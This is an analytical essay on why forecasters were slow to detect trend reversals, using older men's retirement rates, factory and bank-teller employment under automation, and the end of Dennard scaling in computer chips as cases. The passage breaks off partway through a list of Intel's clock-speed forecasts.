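| White men aged | 1984 | Projected for 1995 | Actual 1995 | Projection's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 54.3 | 8.0 too low | 2.4 too high |
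| 65–69 | 24.8 | 16.8 | 27.4 | 10.6 too low | 2.6 too low |
| 70 and over | 11.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 3.4 too low | 0.2 too low |

Part of the error comes from the 1994 survey change, which raised measured participation among older people. Under the old survey, the 27.4 percent rate would have been about 25.3 percent, still 8.5 points above the projection. The bureau correctly projected the 1995 participation rate for all adults, 66.6 percent, but only because errors at other ages canceled the errors for older people.

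Economists outside the bureau were no quicker to notice the reversal. Burtless and Munnell (1990), in *Does the Trend toward Early Retirement Create Problems for the Economy?*, assumed the trend was continuing, five years after it had stopped, though they thought a shortage of young workers in the 1990s might persuade employers to keep older ones. Levine and Mitchell (1991), in *Expected Changes in the Workforce and Implications for Labor Markets*, predicted that the trend would slow and perhaps reverse "in the next few decades." They were right about the direction, but a few decades is too long a period to test the prediction's timing, and the slowdown they expected had already happened.

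In *Retirement and Labor Force Behavior of the Elderly*, a chapter in a 1994 National Academies volume, Quinn and Burkhauser compared men's labor force participation in 1985 and 1990 at each age from 55 to 70. It had risen at 11 of the 16 ages, including 8 of the 10 ages over 60. If the old decline of a percentage point or more a year had continued, participation would have fallen at nearly all of them. They concluded that the trend "may have stopped or even reversed." Their main doubt was that men might still be retiring earlier by cutting their hours, since the share of employed men 65 and over who worked part-time had grown from 38 percent in 1970 to 49 percent. Later data have removed most of that doubt. Coile found that the share of all older men who worked part-time was essentially flat after 1990 while employment rose, so part-timers became a smaller fraction of older workers.

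The next report of a change came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Herz (1995), in *Work after early retirement*, wrote that older men's labor force participation had leveled off "for the first time on the record," but this had happened during a long expansion, when employers were short of workers. After the 1990 recession, she noted, companies cut costs with layoffs and early-retirement buyouts, and anecdotes suggested that men were again retiring earlier. She had reason to be careful, since the rate for men in their early sixties fell by more than 2 percentage points between 1990 and 1995.

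By 1999, with the economy booming, Joseph Quinn had become confident enough to tell a conference that "the era of earlier and earlier retirement has come to an end," as Gendell recounts. Quinn had extended the pre-1985 trend lines to 1998 and shown that actual participation had risen further and further above them. Unemployment explained only a little of the gap. The Employee Benefit Research Institute published the same interpretation in *Retirement Patterns and Bridge Jobs in the 1990s* (1999), which dated the trend's "abrupt halt" to the mid-1980s.

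Dora Costa, an economist who had written a history of American retirement since 1880, disagreed with Quinn at the same conference. She thought it premature to call a reversal, because older men's participation had risen before and then resumed falling. In her view, men retired earlier mainly because they were richer. Retirement had also become the norm, and cheap travel and mass entertainment had made it more pleasant. *The evolution of retirement* contrasts this with earlier times, when only a wealthy few could enjoy such a retirement. Costa thought the details of pension rules had mattered little over the long run, and she considered a reversal unlikely unless incomes fell sharply and permanently.

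Quinn accepted much of Costa's historical account. In their January 2000 paper, he and Burtless also named rising wealth as the dominant cause of earlier retirement, and they claimed only "at least a temporary halt" to the trend. They disagreed with her about whether new pension rules and the end of mandatory retirement could outweigh rising incomes. Costa's explanation fits the century before 1985 well, but incomes kept growing after 1985 and older men worked more anyway.

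### How the average retirement age fell while more older men worked

In February 2001 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Americans were retiring later. That October, Gendell published evidence that the average retirement age had started to fall again. He estimated that the median age at which men left the labor force was 62.6 in the late 1980s and 62.0 in the late 1990s.

Gendell estimated how many men in each generation left work over five years:

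W = L₁ × (1 − R₂ / R₁) × √S

L₁ is the number of men in the labor force at the start of a five-year period, R₁ and R₂ are that generation's participation rates at the start and end, and S is the share of the generation that survives the period. For example, men aged 60 to 64 in 1980 had a participation rate of 60.8 percent, which fell to 24.5 percent five years later. Without adjusting for deaths, about 60 percent of those in the labor force had left it. The figure was 48 percent for men aged 60 to 64 in 1995. Gendell added up the departures at all ages over 50 and took the median.

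This median covers only the men who leave work, so it can fall when older men stay on longer. Suppose 100 men leave work, 45 of them at age 58, 10 at 62 and 45 at 66. The median is 62. If 20 of the men who would have left at 66 keep working instead, the median for the remaining 80 is 58, although nobody has retired earlier. Something similar happened in the 1990s. Men in their sixties stayed on longer while men in their fifties left at about the same rate as before, so the younger group made up a larger share of departures. Gendell calculated that changes in the rates of leaving would by themselves have lowered the median by about half a year, while the growing number of workers aged 45 to 54 accounted for a tenth or two of a year.

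Gendell made this argument himself and saw no contradiction between his finding and rising participation. Johnson considered the measure misleading and preferred participation rates for narrow age groups. Johnson's choice is better for judging whether the trend had broken, because men's decisions to keep working can push the median in the wrong direction. Gendell's median measures the age of people who are currently retiring, but it is a poor guide to how long men work.

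His other objection was stronger. In 1994 the government redesigned the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind these figures, and the new questions picked up more older people doing casual or intermittent work. This raised measured participation among men 65 and over by about 8 percent of its previous level, and Quinn had not corrected for it. After the correction, participation among men aged 65 to 69 was more than a tenth above its 1985 level only in 2000. The redesign made almost no difference for men under 65, but their rates had only flattened, which Gendell considered a significant change but not a reversal. That was a fair description of men in their early sixties in 2001, but not by 2016. Even if the redesign's full effect persisted, the 37 percent rate that Coile reports for men aged 65 to 69 would be about 34 percent on the old basis, almost 10 points above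 the low.

Broad age groups also hid the reversal. In Quinn and Burkhauser's chapter, the share of all men 55 and over with jobs fell from 38.4 percent in 1985 to 37.0 percent in 1990. The decline had slowed by more than half but had not reversed. Men were living longer, so the group contained more and more men in their eighties, who seldom work. For a similar reason, participation among all men over 65 did not bottom out until 1991, according to Burtless (2012), in *Who Is Delaying Retirement?*. He also found that men aged exactly 60 kept leaving work slightly earlier after 1991, when the trend had already reversed for men 62 and over.

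### Whether anyone could have called it beforehand

Participation cannot fall below zero, so the decline had to end eventually. At the pace of 1975 to 1985, participation would have reached zero around 2019 for men aged 65 to 69 and around 2041 for men aged 60 to 64. That limit gave no reason to expect a reversal in the 1980s. Employment in other countries also suggested that the American rate could fall much further. By 1989 only about a quarter of French and Dutch men in their early sixties had jobs, compared with more than half of American men.

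Public policy was a better clue. In 1983, two years before the turn, Congress passed a Social Security reform that encouraged later retirement. It made some benefits taxable, scheduled a rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67, and scheduled the pension credit for each year of delay past that age to rise in steps from 3 percent to 8. But most of these changes took effect much later. The credit did not begin to rise until 1990, and the first men to face a higher full retirement age were born in 1938 and turned 60 in 1998.

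The tax on benefits began early enough to explain the reversal, so Johnson tested that explanation. In 1984 the tax was expected to affect only about 10 percent of recipients, mostly those with higher incomes, but the decline in participation ended at every level of education. He also considered whether the reform led men to work longer because they feared further cuts. Younger men had the most reason to fear them, but participation kept falling slowly among men aged 55 to 59 while it rose among men in their early seventies.

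The delay credit mattered more at 65. A 65-year-old who put off a $10,000 pension for a year gained $300 a year for life under the 3 percent credit. Johnson valued that gain at about $4,600, so the delay left him about $5,400 worse off. Until 1990, a man who claimed his pension and kept working lost 50 cents of benefits for each dollar he earned above a limit. Congress cut this to 33 cents in 1990 and abolished it in 2000 for people past the full retirement age. Participation at age 65 rose from 72 percent of the rate at 64 in 1980 to 88 percent by 2001. But the bend in the trend was only slightly larger at 65 than at 64, so Johnson attributed about 6 percent of the change at 65 to these reforms.

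Other explanations also have the wrong timing. Congress raised the minimum age for mandatory retirement from 65 to 70 in 1978, which Johnson considered too early to explain the turn, and abolished mandatory retirement for most jobs in 1986, a year after it. Employers were meanwhile replacing traditional pensions, which often lose value if a worker stays past a certain age, with retirement savings accounts, which do not. Coile reports that the share of private-sector workers with only a traditional pension fell from 28 percent in 1980 to 2 percent in 2014. The shift probably did keep men at work longer, but it was gradual, with no sudden change around 1985. Health was steadily improving too, as it had been for decades while men retired earlier. Johnson concluded that the abrupt change in 1985 remained a puzzle.

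One explanation he did not test is that the forces pushing retirement ages down had ended. Burtless and Quinn point out that Social Security had stopped becoming more generous and company pensions had stopped spreading to more workers. Men who retired before the mid-1980s had received far more than their contributions would have earned elsewhere. The timing roughly fits the reversal. Women's participation also turned upward at about the same time (at age 62, it went from falling 0.2 points a year to rising 0.7), which suggests a shared cause. But rising wealth would also need to have lost much of its influence on retirement at that time, and nobody has shown why it did.

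Coile's later accounting looks more complete. She estimates that men's average retirement age rose by 26 months after 1995 and that known causes explain about 22 of those months. Social Security changes account for about 10 months, the growing number of working wives for 6.5, and the switch in pensions for 4.5. She warns that the estimates come from different studies, so adding them together may be inaccurate. They also begin in 1995, ten years after the decline ended, so they help explain the later rise but not the 1985 break.

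Rising education explains retirement trends in one period but not in another. More educated men retire later, and Coile calculated that better schooling could account for about a third of the rise in labor force participation among men aged 60 to 64 from 1995 to 2016. The same calculation for 1980 to 1995 predicts a rise of 4.1 percentage points, but participation fell by 9.2. A forecaster relying on education in 1980 would have predicted the reversal about fifteen years too early for this group.

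### The recognition lag

Quinn and Burkhauser published their call nine years after the break. Their data ended in 1990, so five of those years went into gathering evidence and the other four into analysis and publication. Five years is about what the detection formula from the productivity case would give. Even if participation at age 62 were as noisy as productivity growth, with typical yearly noise of 1.5 points, a change of 1.4 points a year would take a little under five years to detect.

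Agreement took much longer. Quinn made his confident statement 14 years after the break, and the *New York Times* story appeared after 16 years. Official forecasters were slower still. According to Gendell, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 1999 that participation at 65 and over would be lower in 2005 than it turned out to be in 2000. The bureau first wrote in 2004, 19 years after the break, that the slow change in men's rates "may be ending for older men," citing the new retirement age and the switch in pensions. AARP (2004), the lobby for older Americans, still wrote only that the trend toward earlier retirement "may have come to an end."

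Much of the later debate was about whether the decline in older men's labor force participation would resume, which figures for the 1980s could not settle. Costa knew that participation had risen but expected the rise to be temporary. Her doubts became less convincing only as years passed without another decline.

Coile saw signs that the later rise in participation had slowed or stopped by 2016 among both older men and older women. The Employee Benefit Research Institute, using data through 2017, attributed the growth in the number of older workers since 2007 mainly to the aging of the baby boom generation rather than to a greater tendency to stay at work. Coile could not tell whether the change in participation was a new trend break or an effect of the slow recovery from the 2007–2009 recession. Herz had faced a similar uncertainty after the 1990 recession.

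## Factory workers and bank tellers: jobs that grow with automation and then shrink

Economists still cannot fully explain why American men stopped retiring earlier. They better understand why industries often add workers for decades as their machines improve, then cut jobs as the machines keep improving. That understanding should make the reversal easier to predict. People did expect the fall in American factory and bank teller jobs long in advance, but teller jobs fell decades later than expected and factory jobs fell suddenly. In both cases, much of the decline came from a cause that most forecasters had played down.

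### How automation can add jobs

An industry's employment depends on two numbers:

jobs = demand ÷ output per worker

Automation raises output per worker, which by itself would cut jobs. It also makes each unit cheaper to produce, and if firms compete, the price falls and customers buy more. Whether jobs rise or fall depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops 1 percent.

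Suppose output per worker in the cloth industry doubles, wages stay the same, and competition halves the price of cloth. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83. Each worker now makes twice as much, so the industry needs 2.83 ÷ 2 = 1.41 times as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by a factor of only 1.41, and employment falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and employment stays the same.

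Faster automation makes the change in employment larger, but it does not determine whether jobs grow or shrink. If output per worker quadruples instead of doubling, jobs double at a demand elasticity of 1.5 and halve at 0.5.

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, argues that the elasticity of demand falls as a product gets cheaper. He builds on the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people value some uses of a good more than others. A family will pay a high price for its first set of clothes, but buys cloth for curtains only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut brings in many new purchases. Once the price is low, people already buy cloth for nearly everything they want it for, and another cut adds few purchases. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of these values, the elasticity is above 1 at high prices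 and below 1 at low ones. If an industry's product starts out expensive and its productivity keeps rising, the industry will therefore gain jobs and later lose them.

### Cotton, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Steel jobs grew after American mills adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and car jobs grew after Henry Ford introduced his assembly line in 1913. But between 1958 and 2011, production jobs fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

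Bessen considers two older explanations and finds both incomplete. The first is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. That fits the twentieth century, but cloth was just as much a necessity in the nineteenth, when demand for it soared. Prices also changed far more than incomes did. Real income per person rose about 30-fold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold. The second is that factories lose workers because their productivity grows faster than the rest of the economy's. But from 1860 to 1900, output per hour grew faster in steel than on grain farms, and steel mills were hiring rapidly.

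To test his own account, Bessen fitted a demand curve to consumption per person in each industry, with output per hour as the only explanatory variable. The curves explain 98 to 99 percent of the variation. The last row of the table comes from these curves.

| | Cotton and synthetic cloth | Steel | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
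| Elasticity at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Ceiling on yearly demand | 133 yards per person | 0.68 tons per person | 65 per 1,000 people |
| Share of the ceiling at which elasticity falls to 1 | 24% | 52% | 70% |

The share differs because some goods have a wider range of uses. People wanted cloth for many purposes, at very different prices, so demand grew early and its elasticity started to fall early. Most car buyers entered the market at similar prices, so car sales and jobs grew very rapidly, and demand stayed elastic until it was much closer to its ceiling.

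If the population were constant, jobs would peak when the elasticity reached 1. A growing population pushes the peak later, because it adds customers:

growth in jobs ≈ (elasticity − 1) × growth in output per worker + population growth

If output per worker grows 3 percent a year and population grows 2 percent, roughly the American rates of the nineteenth century, jobs keep growing until the elasticity of demand falls to about a third. By Bessen's numbers, the elasticity of cotton demand fell below 1 around the 1860s and reached a third only early in the twentieth century, when textile jobs peaked.

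This explains the reversal well, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the date. Bessen fitted his curves to records that run for decades past the peak. His demand curve looks S-shaped when plotted against output per hour on a logarithmic scale, and an analyst in 1870 would have had to guess the ceiling when demand had reached only about a quarter of it. The elasticity is easier to track because it shows up as the gap between growth in sales and growth in output per worker. If that gap has been narrowing for decades, the theory gives a reason to expect it to close.

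Bessen also tested the theory on computers. If demand for factory goods is closer to its ceiling than demand for most services, computers should help factory jobs less than other jobs. In his simplest comparison of industries from 1984 to 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. Neither figure is reliable on its own. The gain outside manufacturing becomes a loss when he compares each industry only with its own past, and the manufacturing loss disappears when he corrects for the possibility that growing industries buy more computers. But manufacturing did worse than other industries in every version.

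### When American factory jobs fell

Factories employed about a quarter of American workers in the 1950s and employ less than a tenth now, although their output has kept a constant share of the economy at constant prices, according to Rodrik (2016), in *Premature deindustrialization*. The number of factory jobs was 18.4 million in 1983 and 18.3 million in 1994, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Releases New 1994-2005 Employment Projections* (1995), while the factory share of jobs fell from 20.5 to 16.1 percent because other employers were hiring. So the share began to fall in the middle of the twentieth century, but the number stayed roughly level until about 2000, then dropped by about a third in ten years, from some 17 million to 11.5 million.

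Official forecasters expected blue-collar jobs to decline. In 1985, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz wrote in *Occupational employment projections* that many blue-collar occupations that had grown in the past would shrink by 1995. Ten years later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that factory jobs would fall by 1.3 million, or 7 percent, between 1994 and 2005. Its most pessimistic scenario was a fall of 11 percent.

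By 2000 the forecast looked wrong, because factories employed slightly more people than in 1994. Employment then fell sharply, and by 2005 it was about 16 percent below its 1994 level. That figure uses a consistent definition of manufacturing, because the bureau has since moved some industries, such as publishing, out of the category. The bureau had correctly forecast a decline, but the actual one was more than twice as large, and nearly all of it came in the last five years. Even then, *Occupational employment projections to 2014* (Hecker, 2005) projected that production occupations would only "decline slightly" over the next decade. Factory employment fell by about another 15 percent in that decade, which included the deep recession of 2007–2009.

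In 1992 the presidential candidate Ross Perot warned that a trade agreement with Mexico would pull many factory jobs out of the United States. The agreement took effect in 1994, and factory employment rose for several more years. The big trade shock came later, from China, which joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001.

### Automation or imports

Rising productivity explains the long decline in the factory share of jobs fairly well, but it explains a sudden break in the trend less well. If output per worker grows 3 percent a year and sales of American-made goods also grow 3 percent, the number of jobs stays level. For jobs to start falling steeply, productivity growth has to jump or sales growth has to drop. Imports can reduce sales growth, because customers keep buying but spend a smaller share of their money on American-made goods.

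Bessen uses a model to estimate roughly how many jobs an industry would have lost from rising productivity and saturated demand alone, and compares that with the actual loss. These two factors account for 71 percent of the jobs lost in textiles and 80 percent in steel from 1950 to 2011, but only 35 percent of the textile jobs lost since 1995. He concludes that most of the remaining loss came from foreign competition.

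Foreign competition hurt American textile and steel makers through the industries that buy cloth and steel, so direct import figures understate its effect. In 2005 net imports were only 8.9 percent of domestic production in textiles and 5.2 percent in steel. But American clothing makers lost sales to foreign ones, who bought their cloth abroad, so American mills lost customers.

The other 65 percent of the loss includes the effects of recession and changing tastes as well as trade. Textiles were unusually exposed to imports, and the 104,000 textile jobs lost after 1995 are a small part of the more than five million factory jobs lost after 2000. A similar estimate for industries such as machinery could be quite different.

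Economists disagree about why factory jobs disappeared partly because they use different baselines. If output per worker had stayed constant, today's output would need far more workers, so by that comparison automation removed most factory jobs. But automation was already under way in the 1980s and 1990s, when factory employment was level, so something else must explain why employment then fell. Predicting a reversal requires this second comparison, which makes the case for imports stronger, though Bessen's numbers support that case directly only for textiles. The two causes also work together. After decades of productivity growth, factory employment stayed level only while sales kept growing, so losing sales to imports led directly to job losses.

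### Countries that industrialized later

The factory share of jobs has risen and then fallen in many countries, so forecasters have a reference class. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) found that countries that industrialized later reached their peak at lower incomes and with a smaller share of workers in factories. *Premature de-industrialization* (2015), a blog summary of Rodrik's estimates, puts the peak for a typical country of 27 million people at about 20 percent of employment, at an income of about $5,500 per person. Since 1990 the peak has come earlier and lower still. In Britain, by contrast, factories employed a third of workers as late as the 1970s.

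Rodrik attributes the shift to both globalization and labor-saving technology. When foreign factories become more productive, the world price falls, and a country that industrializes late and is open to trade gets the lower price whether or not its own factories have improved. Its customers buy more, but much of the extra demand goes to foreign producers. East Asian countries with strong manufacturing exports have largely escaped the trend, which fits this account because they win those sales.

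A forecaster who used Britain's history to predict when factory employment would peak in a country that industrialized after 1990 would have expected the peak much later than it came. The comparison would have been reasonable at the time, because only the older industrial countries had completed the rise and fall.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

American banks began installing ATMs around 1970. MX's *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post by a banking software company, cites a prediction in a 1973 *New York Times* article that the machines would replace up to 75 percent of tellers. According to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the number of ATMs grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

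Bessen's explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015) made the case famous. Between 1988 and 2004, ATMs helped cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

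Thirteen tellers in each of 1.43 times as many branches makes about 7 percent fewer urban tellers, not more. Even if cheaper branches caused all of the growth in branches, the implied elasticity is about 0.83, which is below 1. They did not cause all of it, because the population was growing and, as the blog Conversable Economist pointed out, states were relaxing their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s. Deregulation and population growth probably caused much of the growth in branches that popular accounts credit to the cash machine.

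Official data also suggest that 13 tellers per branch was not typical. The government's career guide entry *Tellers* lists 608,000 tellers in 2006. With around 90,000 bank branches, that makes about seven per branch, so Bessen's figure must describe larger city branches.

### The fall after 2010

Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had dropped by about 20,000 by 2023. Teller jobs fell too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* entry lists 339,200 jobs in 2025, 44 percent fewer than in 2006.

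In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) agrees with the popular view that ATMs did not reduce the number of tellers, but argues that mobile banking later did. In his account, ATMs took over tasks inside the branch, so customers still came in and banks still found work for tellers, whereas mobile banking removed the reason to visit. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks also notes that people began to cite tellers as proof that technology does not destroy jobs at about the time the number of tellers started to fall.

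Bessen described this kind of job loss before Oks did, though he did not apply it to tellers. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), he traced what happened to 271 occupations listed in the 1950 census. Automation was the main cause of disappearance for only one, elevator operators. Others, such as telegraph operators, disappeared because people stopped needing the service. The decline of tellers since 2010 looks more like that of telegraph operators.

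The financial crisis weakens Oks's timing argument because it came at about the same time as the smartphone. He answers that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007 and kept falling after banks had recovered. Better evidence comes from comparing places. Narayanan and his colleagues found that banks recently closed about 5 percent of branches a year where depositors were quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and less than 2 percent where they were slowest. This gap in closure rates has widened over time. The quick-moving customers tend to be younger and more educated, and they take up mobile banking sooner. Phones therefore seem to hurt branches both by cutting visits and by making it easy for customers to move their deposits elsewhere, which makes branches less profitable.

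Phones were only one cause of the decline. In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026), the investment company's chief economist, points to a law passed in 2000 that made fully digital banking possible by making electronic signatures legally binding. He reports that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. The number of tellers per branch has also kept falling, from about seven to about five. As a rough estimate, branch closures explain two-fifths of the lost teller jobs, and smaller staffs at the remaining branches explain the rest. Phones probably contributed to both, as did better cash machines, which the bureau expects to take over even more of tellers' work.

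Estimates of the fall in bank teller jobs differ. Oks counts only full-time tellers, whose number fell by about half, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. The sources agree that teller jobs declined, and roughly on when.

Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that there are more tellers today than when the ATM was invented. Oks calls this wrong, but the answer depends on which count is used. Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a University of Michigan case study, puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970. By that figure, Vance's statement is still literally true of all tellers, though it leaves out the loss of more than 260,000 jobs since 2006.

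### What forecasters said about tellers

In 1996 Morisi, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* that banks were managing more assets with fewer workers, and that ATMs, mergers and bank failures may have contributed. Teller numbers held up, and the bureau became more optimistic. In its career guide, it described an "improved outlook" and projected 13 percent growth in teller jobs from 2006 to 2016. Banks were opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and keeping them open longer. In the same entry, the bureau wrote that telephone and internet banking was spreading rapidly and would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run." Teller jobs began to decline about three years later.

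| Official projection | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, 1994–2005 | −7% | about −16% |
| Tellers, 2006–2016 | +13% | −17% |
| Tellers, 2016–2026 | −8% | −33% by 2025 |
| Tellers, 2025–2035 | −13% | not yet known |

The bureau noticed the reversal after it had happened, and then underestimated its speed. Others took longer to notice, partly because they were looking at broader averages. In October 2017, BusinessLIVE's *Why the bricks-and-mortar bank branch is still standing strong* reported International Monetary Fund figures for 134 countries and territories. The average was 17.0 bank branches per 100,000 adults in 2016, down from 17.5 in 2012. That average had barely moved, but American banks had been closing more branches than they opened every year since 2010.

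In June 2011 President Obama named ATMs as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with fewer workers. The teller figures up to then did not support him, and economists later used them to correct people who made the same argument. But when he spoke, teller jobs were just beginning a long decline, for a reason other than ATMs.

### Level totals and opposing trends

Both factory and teller employment stayed roughly level for years because two large trends cancelled out. Bessen's figures imply that the number of tellers per urban branch fell about 2.7 percent a year while the number of branches grew about 2.2 percent a year. Because total teller employment changed little, the total alone would not have shown that it depended on branch growth. Once the number of branches stopped growing, teller jobs would have fallen about 2.7 percent a year even if automation had continued at its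 old pace. Factory employment depended in the same way on sales growing as fast as output per worker.

This explains how people could name the right cause and still get the date wrong by decades. The forecasters of 1973 were right that cash machines would reduce the need for tellers, but their prediction held only if the number of branches stayed about the same. When the number rose, the prediction failed, and many people concluded that automation was no threat to tellers, though the failure showed only that branch growth could offset it. Automation was the familiar explanation for factory job losses, and forecasters who expected it to continue at its usual pace predicted a gradual decline. They left out a sharp loss of sales to imports.

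A forecaster can do better by breaking the total into its parts and asking what keeps the growing part growing. In 2007 that meant asking how long banks would keep opening branches as their customers moved online. The bureau described both trends in the same entry, but projected growth because branches were still opening. The answer to that question would still have been uncertain, because internet banking had existed since the 1990s without emptying the branches, and the iPhone was only months old.

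The bureau's latest projection has a similar weakness, although the bureau now expects both fewer branches and fewer tellers in each. It projects that teller jobs will fall about 1.4 percent a year until 2035, but they fell more than 4 percent a year between 2016 and 2025. At that faster pace, the number of tellers would drop to the bureau's 2035 figure of 294,500 by about 2029.

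## Computer chips: many false alarms and one real break

Progress in computer chips depends on at least five trends, and people often call all of them Moore's law, a mistake that *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) traces to the popular press. Experts have been announcing the end of Moore's law for about fifty years, and most of these announcements were false alarms. But one of the other trends did break in the early 2000s, while Intel, the largest chip maker, was still forecasting that it would continue.

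A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The five trends are:

- The number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that it was doubling every year. This is Moore's law in the strict sense.
- Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, in gigahertz (billions per second).
- Power per unit of chip area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to keep it constant while transistors shrink. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.
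- Computations per unit of energy. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that this doubled about every year and a half, a pattern now called Koomey's law.
- Cost per transistor. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, estimated that it fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in 35 years, which means it halved about every 19 months.

### The slowdown that Moore predicted

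In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten more years, from about 60 to about 60,000, and the industry roughly kept to that pace. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains how he revised the forecast in 1975. He attributed the past growth to larger chips, finer lines, and designers' "cleverness" in wasting less space.

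Larger chips and finer lines accounted for about 60 percent of the doublings. The newest memory chips had no wasted space left, so cleverer design could add nothing more. If the other two sources continued as before, the number of components per chip would double every 1.7 years instead of every year. Moore rounded the 60 percent share down to half and predicted a doubling every two years.

Moore expected the slowdown around 1980 because he knew Intel was preparing a new type of memory chip, which he thought would keep the old pace going until then. Radiation from the packaging corrupted data in those chips, so they never reached the market, and growth slowed immediately. Moore was right about the cause of the slowdown and nearly right about its size, but his date was five years late, which he blamed on "too much information."

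### Dennard scaling, step by step

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers reduce every length and voltage in a transistor by the same factor, k.

1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed.
2. The current through each unit of width therefore stays the same. The transistor is k times narrower, so its total current falls by k.
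3. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
4. The transistor is k times shorter and k times narrower, so its area also falls by k².
5. Power and area fall by the same factor, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

Smaller transistors are also faster. The time a transistor takes to switch is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times voltage, divided by current. All three fall by a factor of k, so switching time does too. With a k of 1.4, typical of one chip generation, a manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors into the same area. Each runs 1.4 times as fast on half the power, so the chip gets no hotter. Dennard and his colleagues built transistors with a k of 5, and the measurements matched the theory closely.

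Chip makers never followed the recipe exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that processors ran at 5 volts through four generations and their voltage began to fall only in the mid-1990s. Designers also roughly doubled the clock speed with each generation, more than smaller transistors alone would have allowed. As a result, power per unit of area rose about 30-fold in two decades.

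### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on it passes a threshold. Below the threshold it still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Horowitz and his colleagues give an example in which lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size.

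Suppose the threshold starts at 0.4 volts, as in one of Dennard's small transistors. One generation of scaling lowers it to about 0.29 volts and multiplies the leakage by 27. A second lowers it to about 0.20 volts and raises the leakage to about 280 times the original. For decades leakage was so small that such increases didn't matter, but by the early 2000s it had become a noticeable share of a chip's power.

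Chip makers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold voltage. They could have kept cutting the supply voltage alone, but a transistor slows down as its supply voltage approaches its threshold. The supply voltage fell slowly or not at all starting with the 130-nanometer generation, which reached the market in 2001.

A transistor's switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. The table shows how a chip changes over one generation, with k = 1.4, if voltage falls and if it doesn't.

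| | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With a fixed voltage, raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rises 40 percent per generation, so designers also had to switch off parts of the chip that were not in use.

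### Who saw the break coming

As Horowitz and his colleagues point out, Dennard's 1974 paper noted the fundamental problem, that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired." Dennard and his colleagues considered cooling the chip in proportion to its size, but rejected the idea because it would upset the other scaling rules. They raised leakage as a concern for memory chips, which lose data when current leaks away. But they didn't connect it to heat in processors or give a date, so their warning was not a prediction of a reversal.

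By 2001 Intel's engineers knew power was a problem. Slides by Rusu (2001) showed the supply voltage falling by only about 15 percent per generation instead of 30. That February Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief of architecture, told a conference that Moore's law looked safe for a decade but that chips faced "fundamental power limitations" (Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). He warned that on their current path chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by 2010 and as hot as the sun's surface by 2015 (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). Among other remedies, he proposed putting several processors, called cores, on one chip, which the industry later did.

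Intel still forecast much higher clock speeds both before and after this warning:

- In late 2000 Intel expected 10 gigahertz by 2005, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*.
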